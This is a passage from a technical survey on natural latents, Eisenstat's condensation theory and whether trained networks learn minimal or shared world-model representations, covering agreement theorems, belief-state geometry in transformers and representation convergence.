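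Two simple deterministic latents are always available. A constant has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is I(X₁; X₂). A copy of X₁ is an exact mediator, and its only error is H(X₁ | X₂). *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reports that for pairs of bits, the best deterministic latent is usually close to one of these two. For a fair bit and a noisy copy of it, the constant is better when the noise flips the bit more than about 11% of the time. A stochastic latent can lie between the two, and its advantage is greatest near that threshold.

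This suggested proving that no stochastic latent can do much better than the best of these simple ones, but a reader pointed out that the claim fails for longer strings. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of 2k random bits that agree on the first k bits and are independent on the rest. The first k bits are an exact natural latent, yet the constant and both copies each have an error of k bits.

Harwood and Gillen guessed in January 2026 that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two. It took seven months. In August 2026 Lorell published a proof that he had developed over about a month with large language models. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem concerns any two observables with finitely many values. It establishes that there is a constant C, the same for all distributions, and for each distribution a function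 Γ of the observables, such that every latent Λ satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

The left side is the total deterministic error of Γ, and the bracket is the total stochastic error of Λ. C does not depend on how many values the observables have. In a computer-checked proof, the formal statement may differ from the intended one. Here, another researcher had already formalized the conjecture independently, and a few extra lines of code were enough to prove that version from Lorell's.

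### How much does the constant matter?

Lorell's proof gave C = 1771. Other contributors soon reduced it to 698 and then to 96, also in Lean. Lorell's numerical experiments had suggested that the best possible constant is about 1.84, but a later example showed that it is at least 1.948.

A constant latent has a total error of I(X₁; X₂), the information that X₁ and X₂ share. With C = 96, the theorem therefore guarantees a better latent only if the stochastic errors add up to at most about 1% of that information. For the two batches of 1,000 flips, they add up to about 26%, so the theorem only guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, while a constant latent has an error of 3.9 bits.

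Longer batches help very slowly, because the stochastic errors stay at about one bit while the shared information grows by one bit each time the batch length quadruples. The batches would need more than 10⁵⁸ flips for the theorem to improve on a constant, though a hundred flips would be enough if C were 2. The theorem therefore answers the question in principle, but rounding the bias by hand is still better for an example as ordinary as a biased coin.

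The proof also gives little help in finding Γ. Lorell published it without a prose version and hopes to find a simpler proof, ideally a constructive one. With finitely many values, one could in principle try every function, but even the cells of a 16-cell table can be grouped in about 10 billion ways.

Contributors have also extended the theorem to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on the number. The extension covers latents that any single observable nearly determines, latents that require all but one of the observables, and the cases in between. For the agreement theorem, Wentworth and Lorell recommend avoiding large numbers of observables where possible, because their error bound grows with the number. They suggest treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than 1,000 separate observables.

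### Why the theorem adds up the errors

The theorem bounds only the total error, so Γ may have a larger mediation error than Λ and make up for it with smaller redundancy errors. One contributor had wanted a stronger result, in which Γ is at least as good a mediator as Λ and its redundancy errors are at most a constant times larger, but that result is false.

Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, so they share 0.531 bits of mutual information. Let Λ equal X₁ with probability 1%, independently of both bits, and otherwise be blank. Its mediation error is 99% of 0.531, or about 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to 1% of 0.469, or about 0.005 bits.

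A constant Γ has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, which is slightly too much. Any other function of the two bits takes different values on at least two pairs of cells that share a row or column in the 2×2 table. Each such pair adds 0.234 bits to the redundancy errors, for a total of at least 0.469 bits, which is 100 times the total for Λ. If Λ equalled X₁ one time in a thousand, the ratio would be 1,000, so no fixed factor is large enough.

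The failure depends on requiring Γ to mediate exactly as well as Λ. A stochastic latent can be a copy some of the time and a constant the rest, so it can reach any point between the two, but a deterministic function must be one or the other. If Γ is allowed even slightly more mediation error than Λ, the constant becomes acceptable once Λ is blank often enough. The failure does not appear in the total error, which is about 0.53 bits for both Λ and the constant.

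### Is there a largest approximate redund?

In the exact case, a largest redund always exists, even when no natural latent does. In *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* (May 2025), Wentworth and Lorell offered a second bounty for a proof that this also holds approximately. They consider all latents whose stochastic redundancy errors are at most ε, and ask whether some latent Ω contains nearly all the information about the observables that any of these latents contains. Ω must also be nearly determined by the observables and have redundancy errors of at most a small multiple of ε. A proof with good enough bounds would also have settled the first conjecture.

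A reader sketched a counterexample in reply. Suppose X₁ is a string of n fair bits, and X₂ is a copy in which each bit is independently flipped 0.8% of the time. Any single bit of X₁ is a redund with an error of 0.067 bits, so Ω would have to contain nearly all the information in each of the n bits. The reader expected Ω's redundancy error to grow with n, while the permitted error stays at a small multiple of 0.067 bits.

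This last step holds, although the reader left it unproved. A latent with no redundancy error for one of the noisy pairs carries no information about that pair, because all four combinations of values are possible. A latent that contains most of the information in the bit therefore has an error of at least some fixed positive amount for that pair. Since the pairs are independent, the error for the whole string is at least the sum of the errors for the pairs, so it grows in proportion to n.

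So the answer to the question as posed is no, but the answer to a modified version could still be yes. The reader suggested judging a redund by the fraction of its information that the observables share, so that a latent covering n pairs could have n times the error of a latent covering one pair.

### When the agents' predictions differ slightly

All of these bounds measure the errors under one distribution, which Alice and Bob are assumed to share. Sometimes a small disagreement between them doesn't matter. In the earlier example, Alice thinks X₂ is a perfect copy of a fair bit, and Bob thinks it is wrong one time in a million. The bit is still an approximate natural latent for Bob, with an error of only about 0.00002 bits.

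But close predictions are not enough in general, because a rare event can involve a lot of information. Suppose two screens normally show the same colour, which is red or blue with equal probability. Occasionally both show static instead, with a different pattern of a million random black and white pixels on each screen. Alice thinks this happens once in 100 million observations, and Bob thinks once in a thousand. Their predictions are otherwise identical, and each expects the other's log loss to be higher than their own by less than 0.02 bits per observation.

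Suppose Alice's latent is the colour or, if there is static, the pattern on the first screen. The second screen reveals the colour but not the pattern, so in Alice's model the latent has an error of 0.01 bits, and she has little reason to look for a better one. Bob's latent is "red", "blue" or "static", which is an exact mediator. In Bob's model, knowing his latent leaves an average of 1,000 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, because one time in a thousand there is static and he would have to specify a million pixels.

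Alice could avoid the problem by leaving the pattern out of her latent, but doing so would barely lower her error by her own measure. The gap matters most for agents of unequal ability. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not show that a machine only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world would need latents that determine people's natural latents for that part. It would show this if it tolerated small differences in prediction.

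The workaround replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. The observables are two particular strings of data instead of random variables, and the uncertainty about one string given another becomes the length of the shortest program that computes the first from the second. A latent is nearly a redund if a short program can compute it from either string. It is nearly a mediator if, given the latent, describing the two strings together takes almost as much code as describing them separately. Program lengths follow nearly the same addition rules as entropies, so the earlier inequality still holds with small corrections. Alice and Bob no longer need the same probabilities, and if one of them relies on extra background knowledge, the error terms include the length of a program that encodes it.

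One reader objected that this version doesn't really solve the problem, because both agents must still have exactly the same data. It also does not apply directly to two forecasters who assign different probabilities to data neither has seen. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so the agents may be unable to check whether their latents meet the conditions.

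## What can be shown when a world model has many overlapping concepts?

The agreement theorems in the last two sections concern a single latent for a fixed set of observables. A realistic world model has many concepts, each relevant to some observations but not others. Such a model often has no natural latent, meaning a latent that is both a mediator and a redund, which Wentworth and Lorell showed makes it unique. Even the earlier example with three independent coin flips, where the observables are the pairs (U, V), (V, T) and (T, U), has no natural latent.

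Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) allows a separate latent for every subset of the observables. In this example, U, V and T become three latents, one for each pair of observables. Eisenstat then asks when two agents who organize their models well must end up with the same latents.

### What the score measures

The model has a latent Λ_A for every nonempty subset A of the observables, and A is the latent's scope. Most of these latents are usually constant, and we can ignore them. A latent contributes to every observable in its scope, and the latent variable model condition requires each observable to be a function of the latents that contribute to it. The latents therefore have to preserve all the data, including noise that appears in only one observable.

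Condensation scores a model by how much of it an agent has to read to answer a question. The alignment researcher Abram Demski compares the model's latent variables to notebooks at an information desk. Visitors ask about several observables at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. If the notebooks are well organized, the clerk never fetches an irrelevant fact or the same fact twice.

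Say that Λ_B is above Λ_A if B contains A and at least one more observable. For a set S of observables, the conditioned score is

χ(S) = Σ H(Λ_A | all latents above Λ_A), summed over every A that overlaps S

If A overlaps S, so does every larger scope that contains A. A clerk who fetches Λ_A has therefore also fetched the variables for those larger scopes, so Λ_A contributes only the information they lack. The theory also has a simple score, which adds up the full entropies H(Λ_A), including any information already in the variables for larger scopes.

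The conditioned score χ(S) can't fall below H(X_S), the entropy of the observables in S. If we list the latents that overlap S, with larger scopes first, their joint entropy is the sum of each latent's entropy given those before it. The earlier latents include all those above it, and conditioning on more variables never increases entropy, so the joint entropy is at most χ(S). It is also at least H(X_S), because these latents determine every observable in S.

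### Four letters from two writers

One person writes letters 1 and 2, and another person from the same town writes letters 3 and 4. The town's language is English or French, each writer always uses blue ink or always uses black ink, and each letter contains good or bad news. The language, the two writers' ink colors and the news in the four letters are seven independent facts. Each has two equally likely values, so each contributes one bit. Anyone who reads a letter learns the town's language, the writer's ink color and that letter's news.

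There are several ways to organize this information:

- The layered model attaches the language to all four letters, each ink colour to its writer's two letters, and each piece of news to its own letter.
- The single-latent model puts all seven bits into one latent that contributes to every letter.
- The separate model stores each letter in full and shares nothing.
- The sequential model stores letter 1 in full, then whatever each new letter adds, and needs all the earlier entries to produce a later letter.

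| Question about | Entropy (bits) | Layered | Single latent | Separate | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Letters 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Letters 1 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Letters 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| All four | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 7 |

All four models describe the same distribution, and three of them compress the complete data equally well. Only the layered model reaches the minimum for every question.

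Answering a question can also take extra bits when the concepts are correct but their scopes are wrong. *Elementary Condensation* (Jan Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words that share a topic. If the topic is attached only to words 2 and 3, word 1 needs its own copy. A question about words 1 and 2 then takes 4 bits to answer instead of 3, because the clerk reads the topic twice.

### When does a perfect condensation exist?

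A condensation is perfect if χ(S) = H(X_S) for every S. The proof of the lower bound shows that χ(S) exceeds H(X_S) by exactly the sum of two nonnegative quantities. The first is how much the latents depend on one another in ways that the latents above them don't explain. The second is how much information the latents contain that can't be recovered from the observables in S.

Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 states when both vanish for every question. A condensation is perfect if and only if:

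- every single observable in a latent's scope determines that latent
- the latents form a Bayesian network in which the parents of each latent are the latents above it, so that those parents account for all its dependence on latents that aren't below it.

The layered model of the letters meets both conditions. The model with U, V and T as latents also meets them, so a perfect condensation can exist without a natural latent for all the observables.

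Some distributions have no perfect condensation. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three bits are independent, so a latent that can be computed from either of two bits alone must be constant. Every other latent has only one bit in its scope, and the second condition makes these latents independent. The three bits would then be independent too, but they aren't, because any two determine the third. Demski points out that in cases like this, where learning one variable creates a dependence between others, even an approximately perfect condensation may not exist.

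### A latent is fixed only together with those above it

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. The cone of a scope A consists of Λ_A and all the latents above it. By Theorem 5.15, Alice's and Bob's cones of A determine each other.

The proof extends the argument that every mediator determines every redund. When A = {1, 2}, Alice's cone is a function of X₁ and also of X₂. In Bob's model, each of X₁ and X₂ is a function of the latents that contribute to it. These two groups of latents are independent given the latents they share, which form Bob's cone of {1, 2}. A variable that both groups determine must therefore be a function of that cone. For a larger scope, we repeat the step, adding one observable at a time.

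The theorem doesn't show that individual latents in two models correspond. Suppose Alice's latent for letters 1 and 2 is the colour of the ink. Bob's is whether the ink "matches" the language, where blue matches English and black matches French. Bob's model is also perfect, since anyone who sees the letter knows whether the ink matches. The two latents have zero mutual information, because matching ink is equally likely to be blue or black, but each determines the other once we know the language.

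The simple score can't distinguish them either, since each latent contains one bit and is independent of the language. If Bob's latent instead contained the colour and a copy of the language, the simple score would penalize the copy, but the conditioned score would not.

No latent is broader than the one that contributes to every observable, so that latent is unique by itself. For any other latent, Alice and Bob are guaranteed to agree about what it adds only in the context of the broader latents.

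### What remains when the scores are imperfect

Perfect condensations are rare because one observation seldom determines anything general. Theorem 6.8 covers the imperfect case by using groups of observables, or patches, in place of single ones. Choose k patches that each nearly determine one of Alice's latents, Λ. Let M be the collection of Bob's latents whose scopes overlap every patch. The same argument as before then gives

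H(Λ | M) ≤ H(Λ | patch 1) + … + H(Λ | patch k) + J

where J is a sum of k − 1 terms that measure how far Bob's latents depart from the Bayesian network condition.

For example, suppose that eight sensors report the position of a switch, which is equally likely to be on or off, and that each sensor is independently wrong 10% of the time. Alice's latent is the position, and J = 0. Readings from four sensors leave 0.078 bits of uncertainty about the position, so with two patches of four the bound is 0.156 bits, and Bob's latents in M almost determine the position. But M includes every one of Bob's latents that overlaps both patches, even one that contributes only to sensors 1 and 5.

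Using more patches can narrow M down, which tells us more precisely where Bob keeps the information, but it also makes us less certain that he has it. With four patches of two sensors, the bound is 1.03 bits, which is useless because the position has only one bit of entropy. Eight patches of one sensor would isolate Bob's latent for all eight, but the bound would be 3.75 bits.

### How condensation relates to natural latents

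Results from 2026 connect the two theories in both directions. Given an approximate condensation and any subset of its observables, the latents that contribute to at least two observables in the subset together form an approximate weak natural latent for that subset. Given these latents, the observables in the subset are nearly independent, as they would be with a natural latent, but we may need all but one of the observables to recover the latents.

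For letters 1, 2 and 3, the weak natural latent consists of the language and the first writer's ink. Any two of these letters reveal both, but letter 3 alone doesn't reveal the first writer's ink.

If nearly all the information that the chosen observables share is in latents that contribute to all of them, the collection is an ordinary natural latent, up to a small error. One condensation can therefore contain many natural latents. For letters 1 and 2, the natural latent is the language and the ink, while for letters 1 and 3 it is just the language. There is no natural latent for all four letters, because only the language can be inferred from every letter, and it doesn't explain why letters by the same writer share an ink colour.

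In the other direction, let Λ be a deterministic natural latent with mediation and redundancy errors of at most ε. Attach Λ to all the observables, attach each observable to itself, and leave the other latents constant. For any S,

χ(S) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + H(X_S | Λ) + ε = H(X_S) + H(Λ | X_S) + ε ≤ H(X_S) + 2ε

The first inequality uses mediation and the last uses redundancy, so the error at most doubles. In the exact case, nothing lies above Λ, so Theorem 5.15 implies that natural latents are unique.

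### Weaker kinds of agreement

In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a weaker standard, almost perfect condensation. It limits the number of latents, lets them depart slightly from the Bayesian network condition, and requires only that a large enough part of a latent's scope nearly determine the latent. His example is a collection of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice. One sum reveals little about either die's bias, but many sums involving the same die reveal a lot about its bias.

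How closely two such models agree depends on whether their latents have clearly different scopes. If every pair of scopes within each model differs by enough observables, the latents of the two models should match one to one. If only one model has this property, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If neither model has it, each latent in one is still nearly a function of a few latents in the other. Eisenstat says such theorems can be proved, but he has only outlined the reasoning, not published full proofs, and he wants less artificial examples.

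Later work compared this standard with the conditioned score. A low score for every question implies the approximate network condition and the recovery condition, but not the limit on the number of latents. The converse requires a stronger recovery condition. For the eight sensors, no model can achieve a low score on every question, because recording the switch position leads to a high score on questions about one sensor, and leaving it out leads to a high score on questions about all eight. Almost perfect condensation avoids this problem because it has no conditions on small groups of sensors.

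The number of observables can also be a poor measure of how informative they are. If the observables are the colours of points in an image, a hundred neighbouring points reveal less about the shape of a large region than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat therefore considers replacing the count with a relation that says when one set of points covers another well enough. The theorem still works with such a relation, but the modeller has to choose it, and he would prefer the choice to be approximately unique.

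Scenes with structure at every scale are harder. The rough shape of a tree and the shape of one of its branches are different concepts, but an observer who sees nothing near the branch may not know the tree's shape either. A random walk raises the same difficulty and is easier to analyse. One model can record the walk's position at its midpoint, then at the midpoint of each half, and so on, while another can do the same with slightly different times. Both satisfy the network condition exactly, yet no latent in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Eisenstat expects a few latents in one model to nearly determine each latent in the other, but doesn't know whether a stronger result is possible.

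### Demski's reservations

Demski considers condensation promising because it rewards a model for keeping related information together, while ordinary compression may mix everything together unreadably. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), he explains that the theory starts from agreement about a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and tries to derive agreement about more abstract concepts.

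Demski doubts that the theory is a good model of thought, since it counts the information retrieved but not the computation done with it. The rule that a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the questions also seems artificial to him, though the theorems depend on it. If the clerk could instead work out which notebooks to fetch, the library that minimizes retrieval would compress the answer to each possible question separately, with no shared concepts. Demski suggests counting storage as well, which would make sharing worthwhile again.

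A version of the theory that uses strings and programs in place of probabilities also handles small pieces of information poorly. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random sequence in which 70% of the bits are 1. A thousand such bits contain about 881 bits of information, but storing each as its own string takes at least 1,000 bits, so recording the 70% doesn't reduce the total. Grouping the bits can help, but then answering a question about one bit requires reading the whole group. Eisenstat's remedy is to let the top-level string assign probabilities to the others and to measure each string's size as the negative logarithm of its probability, which can be less than one bit.

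The problem matters less for larger concepts. The same notes describe an image of two red squares on a black background, with one string for the general idea of a red square and one for each particular square. Reproducing one red pixel takes three strings, which is wasteful, but the same three strings reproduce the whole square, and their total length is close to the minimum needed for that.

### First measurements

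The theory gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation, so Kirchner used the score to compare existing ways of extracting features from small language models. He turned each feature into an on/off concept whose scope was the set of word positions it correlated with. One method was a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Another was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most.

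On artificial data with seven planted on/off concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement over storing each observable separately. It scored best when its features were on 15% of the time, the true rate for the planted concepts. It beat principal component analysis on this data and, by a smaller margin, on the openings of children's stories.

The order reversed when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier. Each of the sparse autoencoder's four features represented a single word, while principal component analysis divided the whole list into broad groups, which conveyed more information. The score therefore partly measures whether a method's features have the same form as the concepts in the data.

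On random passages from the web, no method improved on separate storage by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner attributes this to his choice of word positions as observables, since a topic in ordinary text isn't tied to the fifth or the ninth word. He has not tested whether two models that score well find the same concepts. He suggests testing this by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points.

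## Do trained networks learn the minimal representation?

The theorems so far describe what an ideal predictor has to remember. A trained network has learned the minimal representation if it keeps all of that information and nothing else. People can read the information easily only if training also fixes the coordinates in which the network encodes it. Good performance guarantees that an agent has some of the information, and certain assumptions about the world fix the coordinates, but neither makes a network discard what it doesn't need.

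### What good performance requires

An optimal agent can use a world model, but this doesn't show that every good agent must have one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that good agents must at least keep certain distinctions. The proof turns prediction into bets. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and an event, such as "the light comes on". The agent bets on whether the event will happen, and then the environment carries out the actions.

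If the event has probability p given the agent's history, the best bet wins with probability 1/2 + m, where m = |p − 1/2| is the margin of the test. The agent's regret is the fraction of this best success rate that it loses. If it makes the wrong bet with probability w, then

regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

For an event with a probability of 80% or 20%, the margin is 0.3 and the regret is 0.75w. If every test has at least this margin, an agent with an average regret of 1% makes the wrong bet at most 1.3% of the time.

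Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least 0.3. An agent whose memory merges the two histories must bet with the same probabilities after both, so its two probabilities of being wrong add up to 1, and its average regret over the pair is at least 0.375. If a randomly drawn pair and test expose such a mistake with probability q, the agent's average regret is at least 0.375q. An agent with an average regret of 1% can therefore make this mistake in at most 2.7% of draws. The theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal or deterministic, and it covers partially observed environments.

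The conclusion depends on the tests. In the golden mean process, which never produces two 0s in a row, an agent that bets only on the next symbol can always choose 1 and have no regret, even though the process has two causal states. If the agent instead bets on whether the next three symbols will either start with 0 or be 110, the probability of that event is 5/8 after a 1 and 1/4 after a 0, so the agent has to remember the last symbol to bet correctly.

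Even optimal bets show only whether each of the agent's probabilities is above or below 1/2. Nayebi constructs two partly observed environments in which the same bets are always optimal but the probabilities differ. The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, the fraction the agent turns down estimates its probability. The mean squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.1%, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.07.

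When the agent sees the complete state, we can recover the transition probabilities from its bets on how often an action leads from one state to another. Richens and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2025 for agents that do well on every goal, while Nayebi's theorem requires only good average performance.

All these theorems set a minimum on what the agent keeps, but no maximum. The "memory" in the theorem can be any function of the history that determines the agent's bets, so an agent that stores the complete history and works out each bet when asked satisfies the theorem without having any compact state.

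### Does training fix the coordinates?

Suppose the state of the world consists of two independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and a network sees only an unknown nonlinear function of them, such as an image. If we rotate each point of the plane around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, the new coordinates are still independent and have the same distribution. A model that uses these new coordinates as its variables, and undoes the rotation before producing the image, generates the same distribution of images. So no number of separate images can show which variables are the real ones. Hyvärinen and Pajunen established the general problem in 1999.

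The twist is invertible, so it doesn't change the information. But no linear function of the twisted variables recovers the original ones, and researchers usually look for variables in a network by fitting linear functions.

Observing how the world changes can remove the ambiguity. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a training method called LeJEPA, which gives similar representations to related observations, such as neighbouring video frames. To stop the network from mapping everything to one point, LeJEPA also pushes the representations towards a standard normal distribution. The theorem assumes that the n latent variables are independent and standard normal, and that each one changes according to

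z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is new standard normal noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. Klindt and colleagues prove that the loss reaches its minimum exactly when the representation is Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof splits each feature of the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. If ρ = 0.9, linear features of neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, purely quadratic features 0.81 and purely cubic ones 0.729. Any nonlinear part therefore makes neighbouring representations less alike and raises the loss.

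The guarantee depends on the normal distribution. Klindt and colleagues consider all worlds with independent latents, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time. Among these worlds, the normal distribution is the only one for which every optimal representation is linear.

In simulations with up to 1,024 latent variables, a linear function of the representation explained more than 99.9% of the variance in the latents. These simulations satisfied the assumptions, and the network's architecture matched the function that generated the observations. In a harder test with a simulated two-joint robot arm, linear functions explained up to 95% of the variance when the joint angles followed the assumed process. When the images came from the movements of a trained controller, the joint angles never explained more than about half of the variance in the representation, though at the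 best frame spacing a linear function of the representation still explained about 80% of the variance in each angle. The controller's movements broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most.

### Learning what actions do

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan et al., 2026) extends the theory to a latent state that follows z′ = Az + Ba + noise, where a is the agent's action. The network predicts its next representation from the current one and the action. The paper proves that training recovers the state up to an orthogonal map, along with the average effect of every action, if two conditions hold.

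First, no part of the state can be much harder to predict than the rest. If the current state and action explain 90% of the variance in the most predictable direction of the next state, they must explain more than 81% (90% squared) in every other direction. Otherwise a nonlinear function of an easily predicted direction could be more predictable than one of the real latents. In the LeJEPA theorem every latent is equally predictable, so this condition always holds. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since recovery changed smoothly across the threshold in experiments.

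Second, the actions have to vary even when the state doesn't. Suppose z′ = 0.5z + 0.3a + noise, and all the data come from an agent that always chooses a = z. In these data, z′ averages 0.8z. A model that predicts 0.2z + 0.6a fits them equally well, but for z = 1 and a = −1 it predicts −0.4, when the correct average is 0.2.

A little random exploration makes the effects of actions identifiable in principle. But if the exploration has standard deviation σ, a model's squared error on more varied actions can be 1/σ² times its squared error on the training distribution, or 100 times for σ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained with four nonlinear observation functions. Models trained without exploration predicted the results of the usual actions accurately but predicted the results of other actions badly, and planners that relied on these models ended up further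 from their goals.

Both theorems assume that the observations reveal the complete latent state and that the representation has exactly as many dimensions as that state. Large networks usually don't meet the second assumption because their representations have many surplus dimensions.

### Do networks discard the surplus?

A network's output can ignore information that the network stores, so low loss is evidence of sufficiency but not of minimality.

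In a strict sense, ordinary transformers almost never learn a minimal representation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token, where the network predicts the next token. For two given prompts, the squared distance between these states is an analytic function of the network's parameters, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Some parameter settings separate the two prompts, so random initial parameters also separate them with probability one. Gradient descent cannot concentrate the parameters on a set of measure zero in finitely many steps, so the prompts stay separate during training. In billions of comparisons on six language models, Nikolaou and colleagues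 found no two prompts with the same state.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions. Under these conditions, a transformer's last state determines the whole prompt, so HHT and HTH produce different last states even if the task requires only the number of heads.

But the two states might differ only slightly, and a σ-algebra does not distinguish small differences from large ones. It is more useful to ask how similarly a network treats equivalent histories. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with transformers trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination are equivalent, so a model that has learned the map should continue both the same way.

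| Training objective | Legal next turns | Same continuation after equivalent routes | Effective dimensions | Valid routes despite forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 65% | 160 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 100% | 64% | 58 | 95% |
| Next token and next internal state | 100% | 71% | 53 | 95% |
| True street map | 100% | 100% | – | 100% |

All three networks chose legal turns but treated many equivalent routes differently. Teoh and colleagues explain that attention lets a transformer look up earlier tokens, so it has little need to compress the past into one state. Their method, in the third row, adds a loss for predicting the next internal state from the current one and the next token. They prove that if a network optimizes both objectives perfectly, its state is sufficient for predicting the whole future. The proof doesn't show that the state is minimal.

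The second row shows why the number of dimensions is a poor measure of minimality. Predicting several tokens reduced the effective dimensions by almost two thirds, but the network was no more consistent on equivalent routes.

Recurrent networks, which must carry the past in a fixed-size state, also keep surplus distinctions. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that learned to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. This task needs only two states, but the trained network had far more. Merging the redundant ones gave the two-state solution. Apparently, the network's states for some equivalent histories never came close enough during training to merge.

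Prediction tests can't show whether a representation stores more information about the past than it needs for prediction. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) compares a representation with eight states to a minimal one with four. Both predict equally well, although the smaller one stores 23% less information about the past. Both also pass a diagnostic that checks whether adding more history improves prediction.

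### Belief states in transformers

Since 2024, researchers have searched transformers for belief states, which are posterior distributions over a source's hidden states. If the source has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the set of possible belief states can form a fractal.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024) trained a small transformer on such a source and fitted a linear map from its activations to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional activations, became clearer during training, and disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

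A second source produced two random bits, then a third bit that was 1 if they differed and 0 otherwise, and repeated this pattern. This source has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens. Shai and colleagues found these distinctions by combining the activations of all layers. The last layer alone didn't contain the full geometry.

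Large language models show similar patterns for sources that appear only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 sources. After the first 15,000 letters, a linear map from the activations of the best layer explained 83% to 99% of the variance in the beliefs, depending on the model and source. For shuffled beliefs, the variance explained was near zero.

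High scores can be misleading, because activations with thousands of dimensions may only record recent tokens, from which a linear map can estimate the belief. To check this, Balcells and colleagues also used sequences in which each token depended on at most the one before it. They computed the belief that the last few tokens would imply under the original source, then tried to recover it from the activations. The scores were surprisingly high for three of the four families of sources, but in most cases sequences from the original source scored higher.

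In another experiment, shifting the activations in the last third of the layers, at the last ten positions, towards those for a different belief moved the model's prediction towards the one that belief implied. Substituting a random belief did not have this effect. The model therefore uses the shifted part of its activations, but perhaps only to predict the next token. The next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief, and the experiments don't establish whether the other information in the belief affects later predictions.

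Finding beliefs in a network also doesn't show which hidden states it uses. The two minimal generative models of the golden mean process lead to different beliefs, but each set of beliefs is a linear function of the other. If a linear map can recover one set from the network, a second one can recover the other equally well.

A linear map that successfully recovers beliefs from activations does not show that the activations contain nothing else. Balcells and colleagues found that activations from one source predicted the beliefs for related sources better than any linear function of the correct beliefs for that source could. The extra accuracy might come from surplus information or from nonlinear functions of the same belief.

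### Do different networks converge?

If training led to a canonical representation, networks that learned the same things would represent them in the same way. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that representations become more alike as models and datasets grow, even across architectures and types of data. For example, a language model's representation of a caption resembles a vision model's representation of the picture. They suggested that greater capacity, a bias towards simple solutions and training on many tasks could cause this.

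The measured alignment between real models is weak, at around 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect, according to Ziyin and Chuang (2025) in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues that found no alignment between models trained on completely unrelated data.

Perfect alignment is possible in deep linear networks, a simpler setting in which the network multiplies the input by one matrix after another. Two representations are perfectly aligned if the inner products between inputs are the same in both, up to a constant factor. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) presented a theorem about these networks, and Ziyin and Chuang explain the proof. Two networks can be perfectly aligned even if they have different depths and widths and receive the same data in different formats, provided an invertible matrix converts one format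 into the other.

Most solutions that minimize the ordinary loss are not aligned. Multiplying the output of one layer by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the next layer changes the representation but not the predictions. The theorem relies on stochastic gradient descent, which updates the network using small random batches of data. To a first approximation, this adds a small penalty on the size of the gradients.

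For example, if two layers are single numbers, w₁ and w₂, whose product has to be 4, the penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 17 for (1, 4) but 8 for (2, 2). With matrices, the same penalty fixes how much each layer stretches each direction. Every hidden layer of one network is then perfectly aligned with every hidden layer of the other. The proof concerns the minimum of the approximate loss and doesn't show that training reaches it.

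Ziyin and Chuang list six ways in which alignment can fail:

- Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours a different balance between layers.
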